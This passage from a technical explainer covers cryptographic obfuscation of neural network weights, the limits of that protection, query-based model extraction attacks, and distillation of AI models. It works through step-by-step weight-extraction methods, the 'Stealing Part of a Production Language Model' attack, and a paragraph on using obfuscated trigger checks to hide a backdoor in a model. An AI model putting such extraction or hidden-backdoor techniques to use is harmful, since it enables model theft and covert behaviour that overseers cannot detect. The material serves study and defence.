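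The owner could instead compute the random number from the prompt, using a pseudorandom function with a hidden key. Each prompt then always gets the same response, and models with different keys compute different functions. Such a model appears to have high pseudo-entropy, because its responses to a long list of open-ended prompts look random to anyone without the key. If so, the theorem of Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues applies, and the existence of iO would rule out VBB obfuscation of the model against attackers with auxiliary input. But their attack exposes a scrambled summary of the responses and gives no obvious way to recover the weights.

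Barak and colleagues also studied a definition for programs that output random samples, in which the simulator can only draw samples from the program. Its strong form, which lets the adversary return a long output, is impossible if one-way functions exist. Their example program outputs random messages, each with a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Anyone with the obfuscated program can produce any number of tagged messages, but a simulator that has seen q of them cannot write a program that produces q + 1 without forging a tag. Barak and colleagues did not settle whether the weaker form, in which the adversary returns one bit, is possible.

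### When the function determines the weights

Even when two networks compute exactly the same function, iO can hide only the differences between them, and there may be very few. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the function almost always determines the weights apart from the order and scale of the neurons, according to work described in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026).

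For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every architecture with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that the function determines in the same sense. In such a region, a network with a million parameters and a thousand hidden neurons has 999,000 independent ways to change its function, because only the scale of each hidden neuron can vary without changing it. But they also construct other regions where the weights can vary in more ways without changing the function, even though no neuron is redundant. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the function determines the weights of any particular trained network.

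*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single attention layer, which consists of several heads, each with four tables of weights. Two tables, for queries and keys, determine how much each position attends to the others. The other two determine what information the head passes on. Except in a negligible set of cases, two layers that compute the same function have the same weights, apart from the order of the heads and invertible changes that cancel within each pair of tables.

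Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This rotation comes between the query and key tables, so most changes to one table can no longer be cancelled by a change to the other. In a head with 128 dimensions, the changes that still cancel have 128 free parameters instead of 16,384, which leaves iO with less to hide.

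If the function determines the weights, an obfuscated copy contains all the information needed to recover them. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible setting until one matched, so any protection rests on the attacker's limited computing power. (In rounded arithmetic, several nearby settings might match, but they would do equally well for the attacker.)

Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that, in general, efficient indistinguishability obfuscation cannot be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists think very unlikely. Their proof concerns formulas that require several conditions to hold at once, where each condition is met if at least one of three variables or negated variables is true. A threshold network can compute such a formula with one neuron per condition and one more to combine them,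 so the result also applies to obfuscators for threshold networks.

Suppose that obfuscations of equivalent formulas had exactly the same distribution. Someone could then prove that a formula has no solution by publishing random choices that make the obfuscator turn both it and an obviously unsolvable formula of the same size into the same file. If the formula did have a solution, the two files would compute different functions, so they could not match. Every unsolvable formula would therefore have a short, easily checked proof, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

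Against attackers with limited computing power, the best-possible theorem still compares the obfuscated model with equivalent programs of the same size. When the function determines the weights, other networks with the same architecture don't help, because they contain the same weights in a different order or scale. The protection has to come from another kind of equivalent program, perhaps a much larger circuit, from which nobody can efficiently extract the weights. If such a circuit exists and the owner pads the model to its size before obfuscating it, iO hides the weights too.

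## What can be learned from a model by queries alone?

An obfuscated model still answers queries, so even a perfect obfuscator cannot hide what those answers reveal. How much they reveal depends on the function. In *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation*, Saxena and Wyseur (2008) call a family of functions learnable if an efficient algorithm with query access to a random member can write a program that matches that function on every input. The algorithm may fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success stays above some inverse polynomial. For an approximately learnable family, the program only has to be correct on a random input, again with at least that probability.

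Barak and colleagues observed that a function is trivial to obfuscate if queries fully reveal it. The owner runs a reliable learning algorithm L on the original model's answers and publishes the resulting program X. A simulator with query access can also run L, get a program drawn from the same distribution, and do whatever an adversary would do with X. The two probabilities in the virtual black-box (VBB) definition are therefore equal, even though X protects nothing.

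Saxena and Wyseur also state a partial converse, for a stricter standard than VBB. This standard requires the simulator to write, from queries alone, a program that nobody can distinguish from the obfuscated one. Only approximately learnable families can meet it. The obfuscated program answers correctly on random inputs, and anyone with query access can check this, so the simulator's program must pass the same check. The simulator is therefore an algorithm that approximately learns the family from queries.

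### Extracting one neuron

Exact learning works in practice for small ReLU networks. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its output bends where a neuron switches on or off. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recover weights by measuring these bends, and they include publicly released obfuscated models among the attack's targets.

Suppose a network has two inputs, and one of its hidden neurons computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) and feeds the output with weight 5. Near the point (1, 1), the other neurons together add x₁ + 4x₂. The attacker knows none of these numbers, but can find the neuron in three steps:

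1. Hold x₂ at 1 and vary x₁. The output follows x₁ + 4 on one side and 11x₁ − 6 on the other. The two lines meet at x₁ = 1, so some neuron switches at (1, 1).
2. Measure the slopes on each side of the bend. On the left, the output changes by 1 per unit of x₁ and by 4 per unit of x₂. On the right, it changes by 11 and −11. The other neurons contribute equally on both sides, so subtracting leaves (10, −15), which is the neuron's weights (2, −3) times its outgoing weight, 5.
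3. Work out the bias. The neuron's input is zero at (1, 1), so weights of 10 and −15 require a bias of 5.

The attacker now has ReLU(10x₁ − 15x₂ + 5) with an outgoing weight of 1, which is the original neuron rescaled by 5.

However, the bend doesn't show whether the neuron is on to its left or to its right. ReLU(z) equals z + ReLU(−z), so a neuron with its signs reversed makes the same bend if the other neurons supply the extra z. Here the neuron could be off on the left, with the others adding x₁ + 4x₂, or off on the right, with the others adding 11x₁ − 11x₂ + 5. To find out which, the attacker looks for a change of input that changes this neuron's value but no other in its layer. This change affects the output only on the side where the neuron is on. Wide or deep networks often allow no such change, and in those cases Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer,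 of which there are 2^n for n neurons.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to the second layer. These values are harder to control, and about half of them are zero at any given point. A weight multiplied by zero does not affect the output, so the attacker combines measurements from several bends of the same neuron. To tell which layer a bend belongs to, the attacker calculates weights from it as if it came from the current layer. Bends that share a neuron in that layer give matching weights, and the others give results that look random.

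### Deeper networks and fewer outputs

In 2020 the method could extract a digit-reading network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, but the search over signs limited it to at most three hidden layers, with a few tens of neurons in each layer after the first. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced the search with a statistical test. The test nudges the input in two opposite directions, chosen to change one neuron's value a lot and the others' only a little. A neuron that is off blocks the change, so the output usually moves more on the side where the neuron is on. For a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights, this took about half an hour on a 256-core computer, whereas the older method would have had to search 2^256 combinations of signs in each layer.

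That experiment recovered only the signs. It took the rest of the weights as given, but Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that in practice nobody could recover those past the third layer. They found two causes. The equations for deep layers often contained too little information and produced wrong weights, and the attack treated bends from later layers as bends in the layer under attack. After fixing both, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons from queries alone. With 16 neurons per layer, their attack stopped at the seventh layer. It also could not recover some weights. If every bend of a neuron falls where an earlier neuron is off, no bend reveals the weight between them, even though that weight may matter for other inputs.

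These attacks need the network's exact numerical output, but many services return only a label such as "dog" or "cat". An attacker can still find two inputs with different labels and search between them for the boundary where the label changes. This boundary is flat except where a neuron switches on or off, which makes it bend. A team including Carlini used these bends in a 2025 attack that was meant to run in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that the attack doesn't always do so, because some neurons in deep networks are almost always on, and finding an input that switches one off can take exponentially many queries. They instead infer such a neuron's effect from bends in the next layer.

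Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, then carried out the whole label-only attack on networks trained to recognise digits or items of clothing. They recovered every neuron except those that were almost never active.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Hidden layers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Exact output | 1 layer of 128 neurons | 3 million | Largest output error about 2^−25 |
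| Liu and colleagues | Exact output | 8 layers of 8 neurons | 300 million | All relevant weights for about 75% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Label only | 4 layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% (digits) and 100% (clothing) of test inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Label only | 6 layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% (digits) and 99.7% (clothing) of test inputs |

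The test inputs in the last two rows were random noise, so the figures say little about agreement on actual images.

### The final layer of a language model

Simple linear algebra can recover part of a language model from the scores the model gives to tokens. A transformer's last step multiplies a list h of d hidden values by a table W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. The result, Wh, is a list of v scores, one for each token. Usually v is in the tens of thousands or more, and d, the hidden width, is much smaller. If d were 2 and v were 50,000, every list of 50,000 scores would be a weighted sum of the same two lists.

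In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turn this into an attack. They send n prompts, where n is larger than d, and put the score lists side by side in a v × n matrix Q. This matrix equals WH, where each column of H holds the hidden values for one prompt, so its rank is at most d. A singular value decomposition writes Q as UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal of Σ shows how strongly each independent direction contributes. Apart from rounding errors, only d of those entries are nonzero, so counting them gives the hidden width. The corresponding columns of UΣ equal WG for some invertible d × d matrix G, so they give the final layer W up to a change of coordinates.

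"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. The attack also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's service returned only the top few token scores, but users could raise the score of any chosen token until it appeared among them.

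The attack does not reach the earlier layers, which contain nonlinear steps. The owner of an obfuscated model could prevent the attack by having the circuit return only the chosen token, as long as users don't supply the random number for sampling.

### Distillation

Someone who wants a model's abilities may not care about its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to ordinary prompts and trains another model to imitate them. The new model can have a different architecture, and it doesn't have to match the original on every input to do the same job well.

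Early measurements found large gaps between copies and originals. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, report that distilled image classifiers disagreed with the originals surprisingly often, even when they were large enough to match them perfectly. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small language models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models had learned its style much more than its knowledge. Targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover well.

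Developers have since used distillation on a far larger scale. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The label-only attack on a network with four hidden layers and about 13,500 weights needed more than 300 times that many queries, but each query returned only one of ten labels, while an exchange with a language model can return pages of text.

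In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide where requests come from. The targeted capabilities included reasoning, coding and acting as agents. Moonshot allegedly used output from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

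China's Ministry of Commerce called US allegations about AI distillation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times.

The agencies also say that distillation considerably shortened the companies' development times and cut their training costs. But the volume of copied text does not show how much of the progress came from it. The best evidence would be a comparison with the same models trained without that text, which only the companies could make. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April 2026 that distilled copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*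 (2026). He also warned that copying lets developers strip out safeguards.

### What queries do not reveal

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks cannot be learned from queries, such as constant-depth networks that compute pseudorandom functions. Those networks take only bits as inputs, but Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) show similar hardness for constant-depth ReLU networks with real-valued inputs in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*.

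Ito and colleagues compare ReLU networks with block ciphers, which also alternate linear and nonlinear steps. Cipher designers make sure that changing a single input bit disturbs the nonlinear steps throughout the cipher. Training gives a network no obvious reason to behave this way. A ReLU network responds linearly to any small enough change, and extraction depends on this linearity.

Some other hardness results apply only to weaker attackers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a theorem of Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a three-neuron network fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs. An attacker who chooses the inputs avoids this obstacle.

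Large models currently resist exact extraction for more practical reasons. The attacks generally assume 64-bit arithmetic and tiny adjustments to the input. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that the attacks therefore do not apply to its larger image networks, which compute in 16 bits. Language models accept only whole tokens, so an attacker cannot make such small changes to their input. Many also use smooth activation functions, which lack the sharp bends the attacks look for.

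Researchers have weakened some of these obstacles. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reduces rounding errors by combining the separate readings of a neuron's weights that a network's outputs provide. This helps especially in 32-bit arithmetic, though some of the refinements can make the estimates worse at lower precision. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends extraction to a variant of ReLU, including cases where the attacker sees only the highest few probabilities. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a component with smooth activations that is common in language models, but only in isolation, and a user of a complete model can't choose that component's inputs directly.

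An owner can also make the outputs less informative. Returning only a label removes nearly all the information in the output. Label-only attacks still work on small networks, but they need many more queries. Random noise is hard to use as a defence when the program runs on the attacker's machine. If the program draws fresh noise for each run, the attacker can average over many runs. If it computes the noise from the input with a hidden key, repeating a query doesn't help, but averaging over nearby inputs may. Enough noise to stop an attacker is likely to make the answers worse for everyone else. The owner could instead change the network itself, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats one such defence by collecting more bends and regrouping them by neuron.

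Even a good copy can lack behaviour the owner cares about. If a model behaves differently on one secret input among 2^128, a distilled copy will almost certainly miss that behaviour, and obfuscation might keep it hidden. Functions that are nearly constant in this way, called evasive functions, are among the best candidates for provable obfuscation. But if a model is valuable for its everyday answers, an imperfect copy may be enough for a competitor.

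### Queries to a local copy

A company that hosts a model can limit the number of queries, keep logs and close accounts. The US agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious traffic, subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with other providers. These measures require the provider to see who is asking and what they ask.

The owner of an obfuscated model cannot see the queries, because they never leave the recipient's machine. The recipient can also reset any query limit built into the file. Distilling an obfuscated model is therefore easier than distilling a hosted one, although obfuscation still protects the weights better than publishing them would.

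The main remaining limit is the speed of the obfuscated program. If it took one second per response, collecting 16 million responses would take six months on one machine, or less than five hours on a thousand. The smaller label-only attack, which uses 5.3 billion queries, would take 168 years on one machine, or about two months on a thousand.

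## Which functions can be obfuscated with a proof of security?

Most functions with provably secure obfuscators are evasive, meaning they give the same default output on almost every input. The simplest is the password check, which cryptographers call a point function.

### Password checks

Most systems store hashes of their users' passwords, because anyone who copied a file of the passwords themselves could read them all. A cryptographic hash function turns a password into a short string and is hard to reverse. To check a login, the system hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The stored hash and the comparison together form a simple obfuscated point function.

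In *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (1997), Canetti described what such a scheme should hide. Suppose Alice publishes a puzzle in a newspaper and wants to print a short string that lets readers check their answers. Ideally, the string would reveal no more than an editor who answers only "right" or "wrong" to each guess. An ordinary one-way function may not achieve this, because it can reveal half the bits of the solution and still be hard to invert. Any fixed function also reveals something, since its value is itself a fact about the solution. For example, if two users choose the same password, their hashes match.

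Canetti randomized the hash while keeping it checkable. The owner takes a large prime p for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime, picks a random r, and stores a = r² and b = a^h(x) modulo p, where h is an ordinary hash function and x is the password. To test a guess, anyone can raise a to the hash of the guess modulo p and compare the result with b.

With p = 23 and h(x) = 7, choosing r = 5 gives the pair (2, 13), and choosing r = 3 gives (9, 4). The pairs look unrelated, but both accept the password, since 2^7 = 13 and 9^7 = 4 modulo 23. A wrong guess whose hash is 4 gives 2^4 = 16, which doesn't match 13. Password systems use a similar idea when they add a random "salt" to each password before hashing it.

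Canetti's proof relies on a strong form of the Decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under the usual form, someone who sees g, g^a and g^b, for random a and b, cannot efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element. The strong form requires this to hold even when one exponent comes from an uneven distribution, as passwords do, provided that no single value is too likely. The scheme does not protect a weak password, because someone with the stored pair can try a million common passwords, but they could do the same with a true black box.

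### Hyperplanes

In *Obfuscation of Hyperplane Membership*, Canetti, Rothblum and Varia extended this approach from a single point to a plane. The secret is a list of numbers a = (a₁, …, a_d), and the program accepts an input x if the inner product a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d is zero modulo a large prime. The accepted inputs form a plane through the origin if d = 3, or a hyperplane if d is larger.

The obfuscator chooses a random element g of a group whose size is that prime, and publishes g^(a₁), …, g^(a_d). The user raises each published element to the matching xᵢ and multiplies the results. The product is g raised to the inner product, so it equals 1 exactly when the inner product is zero.

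A small example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23. There are 11 distinct powers, and exponents work modulo 11 because 2^11 = 1. If a = (1, 3, 5), the owner publishes 2, 8 and 9. For the input (1, 2, 3), the inner product is 22, which is zero modulo 11, and the user finds that 2 × 8² × 9³ = 1. For (1, 2, 4), the inner product is 27, or 5 modulo 11, and the user gets 2^5 = 9, which shows that this input is not on the plane. The user could find the exponent 5 here by trying all 11 possibilities, but could not work it out in a large group.

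The ordinary Diffie–Hellman assumption is not enough for the proof. For example, it does not appear to rule out an efficient way to compute g^(a³) from g and g^a, although nobody knows one. Canetti and colleagues therefore introduced a new assumption, that if no single inner-product test can distinguish two ways of choosing the secret list, then no efficient algorithm can do so from the published elements. They prove that this assumption holds in the generic group model.

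The proof also works only when the dimension d stays constant as the security parameter grows. Its simulator queries the black box on a prepared list of inputs, picks any plane that fits the answers, and gives the adversary an obfuscation of that plane. For any two planes that the adversary would treat differently, the list must include an input on which their answers differ, and the method for building the list takes time exponential in d. In two dimensions only the ratio of a₁ to a₂ matters, so the program is a point function and the construction reduces to Canetti's 1997 construction.

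According to *Obfuscation of Evasive Algebraic Set Membership* (2022), other researchers later used multilinear maps to handle surfaces defined by polynomials of bounded degree. The paper itself covers much more general sets of this kind.

### Patterns and near matches

A conjunction checks that certain input bits have fixed values and ignores the rest, so it can be written as a pattern with wildcards. The pattern 1\*0\* accepts any four-bit input with a 1 in first place and a 0 in third. If a pattern has 128 random fixed bits, any given guess has a 2^−128 chance of matching. But anyone who finds one match can recover the whole pattern by flipping each bit in turn, because the program still accepts only if the flipped bit is a wildcard.

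Brakerski and Rothblum first obfuscated conjunctions using multilinear maps. Brakerski, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, in *Obfuscating Conjunctions under Entropic Ring LWE*, replaced the maps with a nonstandard variant of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Obfuscators based on standard LWE now exist for conjunctions, which are a special case of the compute-and-compare programs described below.

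Near-match testing accepts any input that differs from a secret string in at most r places. Fingerprint and face recognition need this because two readings of the same person never match exactly. One method assigns a small prime to each position and publishes the product of the primes where the secret has a 1, modulo a larger prime q. Suppose the secret is 110011, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and q = 389. The published value is 2 × 3 × 11 × 13 = 858, or 80 modulo 389.

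A user with the reading 100111 computes 2 × 7 × 11 × 13, which is 57 modulo 389. Dividing 80 by 57 modulo 389 gives 56. The primes for matching bits cancel, so 56 equals a fraction made only of the primes where the strings differ. That fraction is 3/7, because 7 × 56 = 392, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 389. The reading therefore lacks a 1 in the position for 3 and has an extra 1 in the position for 7. A standard algorithm finds such fractions quickly when there are few errors. With too many errors, the numerator and denominator are too large to recover, and the reading fails. Security depends on the assumption that, for long secrets, the published product looks random.

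A successful match reveals the secret string, so the test protects the string only from people who cannot produce a reading close to it. If the secret is a random 1,000-bit string and the test tolerates 200 wrong bits, any given guess succeeds with probability below 2^−128. Real biometric readings are not random strings, and if they cluster, a well-chosen guess may match many people.

Researchers have also obfuscated more complex evasive programs. Galbraith and Zobernig (2020), in *Obfuscating Finite Automata*, obfuscate programs that read an input one symbol at a time and keep track of a single state. These programs can check a public text against a secret regular expression, or search it for a secret phrase. Banerjee, Galbraith and Russello (2023) built a virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method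 uses fast hash functions and has a proof in the random oracle model. They restricted it to evasive trees because queries might otherwise be enough to extract the model.

### Compute-and-compare programs

The broadest of these results covers programs that perform any efficient computation and compare the result with a secret. In 2017, Wichs and Zirdelis (*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*) and Goyal, Koppula and Waters (*Lockable Obfuscation*) independently showed how to obfuscate these programs under LWE. Their constructions are essentially the same but have different names. The owner chooses a function f, a lock value y and a message z. On input x, the program returns z if f(x) = y and rejects otherwise.

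If y is random and secret, nobody can efficiently distinguish the obfuscated program from a dummy made by a simulator that is given only the sizes of f and z. The simulator does not need query access, because it can treat every query as rejected. The program therefore hides f, y and z from anyone who cannot find an accepted input. Someone who finds one receives z, and the definition no longer guarantees that f or y stays hidden from them.

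Wichs and Zirdelis explain that a program almost nobody can unlock is still useful because it has to work correctly for people who have extra information about y. Everyone else sees only rejections, and the security guarantee protects the secrets from them. They allow y to be less than fully random, but it must be hard to predict even for someone who knows f.

The construction first turns each output bit of f into a branching program, which moves through a series of levels with five states each. At each level it reads one input bit, which determines the next state, and the final state gives the output bit. A circuit of depth d needs up to 4^d levels, so this step works only for shallow circuits. The obfuscator then does the following:

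1. It assigns a random-looking matrix A to every state.
2. For each level and each value of the input bit, it picks a secret matrix S with small entries and publishes a matrix C such that AC ≈ SA′ for every state. Here A belongs to the current state, A′ belongs to the next one, and ≈ allows small errors. Finding C requires secret information about the A matrices, called a trapdoor.
3. It repeats this for every output bit with the same S matrices, but new A and C matrices.
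4. Each output bit ends with one matrix for 0 and another for 1. The obfuscator chooses these so that the matrices that spell out y add up to zero.

To run the program, the user starts with the first state's matrix for each output bit and multiplies it by the C matrices that match the input. The result is close to S\*A, where S\* is the product of the secret S matrices along the way and A is the final matrix for that bit's value. The user then adds the results for all the output bits. The total is close to zero if f(x) = y, because the final matrices cancel, and almost certainly not close to zero otherwise.

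The last step is easier to follow with numbers modulo 97 instead of matrices. Let y = 101, and let the final values for the correct bits be 17, 59 and 21, which add up to 97, which is zero modulo 97. If S\* = 3 and the errors are 1, −1 and 1, the user gets 52, 79 and 64, whose sum is 1 modulo 97, close enough to zero to count as a match. If f(x) is instead 111, and the second bit's value for 1 is 8, the same errors give the user 52, 23 and 64, whose sum is 42 modulo 97, too far from zero to count as a match.

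An attacker does not know which final matrices cancel. If y is sufficiently unpredictable, the final matrices are almost indistinguishable from random ones, even though one combination of them is forced to cancel. Wichs and Zirdelis prove that the published matrices then also hide the branching programs, assuming LWE is hard.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets people compute on encrypted data, extends the method to deeper circuits. The owner publishes an encryption of f and an obfuscated program that decrypts a ciphertext and compares the result with y. Decryption needs only a shallow circuit. The user computes an encryption of f(x) from the encryption of f, then runs the obfuscated program on the resulting ciphertext. LWE is enough if the owner fixes a maximum depth for f in advance.

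Goyal and colleagues assume only that LWE resists polynomial-time attacks. Many proofs for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) need a stronger assumption because they consider every possible input in turn. The 2017 constructions have a small chance of producing a program that makes mistakes. *On Perfect Correctness in (Lockable) Obfuscation* (Goyal, Koppula and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem.

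Being evasive does not guarantee that a function can be obfuscated. Wichs and Zirdelis cite earlier work showing that no VBB obfuscator works for every evasive function when attackers have auxiliary input. Some positive results also cover functions that are not evasive. In *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications*, Branco, Döttling and colleagues obfuscate pseudorandom functions under an average-case definition. The outputs of these functions vary constantly but look random, so an attacker again learns almost nothing from queries.

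### Why an ordinary classifier does not fit

A family of programs is evasive if, for any input chosen in advance, a program picked at random from the family almost certainly returns the default output. Cat detectors with different weights are not an evasive family, because almost all well-trained ones answer "cat" when given an ordinary photograph of a cat. Random noise might almost never get that answer, but anyone studying a detector can use photographs instead.

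A hyperplane membership program, like a linear classifier, computes an inner product with secret weights. It accepts an input only if the result is zero modulo a large prime p, which happens for a random input with probability about 1/p. A linear classifier instead accepts any input whose result is above a threshold, so the accepted inputs fill a region, and an attacker can locate its edge with queries.

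For example, suppose a classifier accepts when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is at least 12. An attacker can set x₂ to 0 and vary x₁ to find that the answer changes at x₁ = 4, then set x₁ to 0 and vary x₂ to find that it changes at x₂ = 3. The line through (4, 0) and (0, 3) is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12, which gives the weights and threshold up to a common scale factor.

The hyperplane obfuscator cannot easily be changed to test a threshold. It hides the inner product in an exponent, so the user can tell whether it is zero but not whether it is large or small. Even if a new construction solved this problem, queries would still reveal the weights.

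Compute-and-compare obfuscation doesn't help with this either. The function f could be an entire neural network, but the security guarantee requires an unpredictable lock value, and a label such as "cat" is easy to guess. Deep networks that cannot be fully learned from queries may still contain information that obfuscation could hide, but they are not evasive on ordinary inputs, so none of these proofs covers them.

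Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues (2018) suggest approximating a classifier with a simpler one that existing methods can obfuscate. They consider classifiers that check whether several measurements all fall within given ranges. Some ranges can be written as a single pattern. In three-bit binary, for example, the numbers from 4 to 7 are exactly those that match 1\*\*. The range from 3 to 7 needs a second pattern, 011, so using only the first would misclassify 3. If ordinary inputs often fall within the ranges, an attacker can still find the endpoints by querying the classifier.

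### Parts of a machine-learning system that do fit

In face recognition, a public network can turn a photograph into a string of bits, and an obfuscated near-match test can compare that string with a person's stored string. The obfuscation protects the stored string but not the network's weights. The stored string stays hidden only if strangers almost never match it. If one stranger in 100,000 matches, an attacker with a few hundred thousand photographs will probably find one that the test accepts, and can then use the test to recover the stored string.

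A check for a secret trigger can also be obfuscated with a proof of security, since it is a password check on part of the input. A developer could use one to add a hidden response to a model, which might be a harmless identifying mark or a backdoor. Compute-and-compare obfuscation allows more complicated triggers, such as a message with a valid secret code hidden in its wording, and keeps both the trigger and the response secret from people who cannot activate it. The response could be a key that decrypts a second model's weights, but anyone who knew the trigger could then get the unencrypted weights.

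## How did the first general-purpose obfuscators work, and how were they broken?

For twelve years after Barak and colleagues defined indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), nobody had a plausible way to achieve it efficiently for general programs. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) gave the first candidate. The construction first handles shallow circuits, whose depth grows with the logarithm of their size, and then extends the method to all circuits. It relies on multilinear maps, and attacks on these maps eventually broke it and most of its early successors.

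### From a circuit to a list of matrices

David Barrington proved in 1986 that a shallow circuit can be converted into a branching program, the step-by-step form that compute-and-compare obfuscators also use. Each step reads one input bit and has two five-by-five matrices, one for each value of the bit. Each matrix rearranges five positions. The user picks the matrix that matches the input at each step and multiplies the chosen matrices in order. The product is the identity matrix for one circuit output and a different fixed matrix for the other.

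Computing the AND of two bits takes four steps. Let A move position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let B move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Let I be the identity, which moves nothing.

| Step | Bit it reads | Matrix for 0 | Matrix for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | I | A |
| 2 | x₂ | I | B |
| 3 | x₁ | I | A⁻¹ |
| 4 | x₂ | I | B⁻¹ |

If x₁ is 0, only B and B⁻¹ can appear, and they cancel. If x₂ is 0, A and A⁻¹ cancel in the same way. If both bits are 1, the product is A × B × A⁻¹ × B⁻¹, which doesn't cancel because the order of the moves matters. Position 1, for example, goes to 2, then 1, then 5, and ends at 3.

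Like A and B, this product moves all five positions round in a single cycle, so it can replace either of them in a larger program. Each layer of gates multiplies the number of steps by at most four, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4^d steps, which is about a million when d is 10.

### Hiding the matrices

Garg and colleagues disguise the matrices with a method that Joe Kilian published in 1988. The obfuscator picks random invertible matrices R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, with entries modulo a large prime, and replaces each matrix M in step i with Rᵢ₋₁ × M × Rᵢ⁻¹. When the user multiplies the matrices from successive steps, each Rᵢ⁻¹ cancels with the Rᵢ from the next step.

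With only one matrix per step, this would hide everything except the final product. Suppose there are two steps and the user sees M₁R⁻¹ and RM₂. The first is a completely random invertible matrix Q, and the second equals Q⁻¹M₁M₂. Anyone who knew only the product M₁M₂ could generate such a pair by choosing Q at random.

The user of an obfuscated program needs both matrices at every step that reads the input, however, and can misuse them in several ways:

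- **Inverting a matrix.** In the first step of the AND program, the user sees R₀R₁⁻¹ and R₀AR₁⁻¹. Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives R₀AR₀⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as A.
- **Stopping early.** The user can multiply the first few steps for two different inputs and check whether the program has reached the same internal state.
- **Mixing inputs.** The user can treat x₁ as 1 in step 1 and as 0 in step 3. If x₂ is 1, the product is A × B × I × B⁻¹, or A, which no real input produces.

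A multilinear map prevents the user from inverting matrices. The obfuscator publishes every matrix entry in encoded form, with a label for its step. The user can add and multiply encodings, but can test a result for zero only if it combines one encoding from every step.

The obfuscator makes partial results useless by extending each matrix's diagonal with random numbers. Partial products then differ even when the program is in the same state. Two extra lists of numbers, one at each end of the program, contain zeros that remove the random numbers from the final result.

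Mixing inputs requires a different defence. The obfuscator multiplies each matrix by a random number and adds a dummy program, made only of identity matrices, with random numbers of its own. The numbers differ between the two programs, but their products agree for every consistent choice of an input bit. For example, the matrices that read x₁ could have these multipliers:

| | Main program, steps 1 and 3 | Dummy program, steps 1 and 3 | Products |
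|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 3 and 14 | 6 and 7 | 42 and 42 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 and 15 | 5 and 6 | 30 and 30 |
| 1 in step 1, 0 in step 3 | 2 and 14 | 5 and 7 | 28 and 35 |

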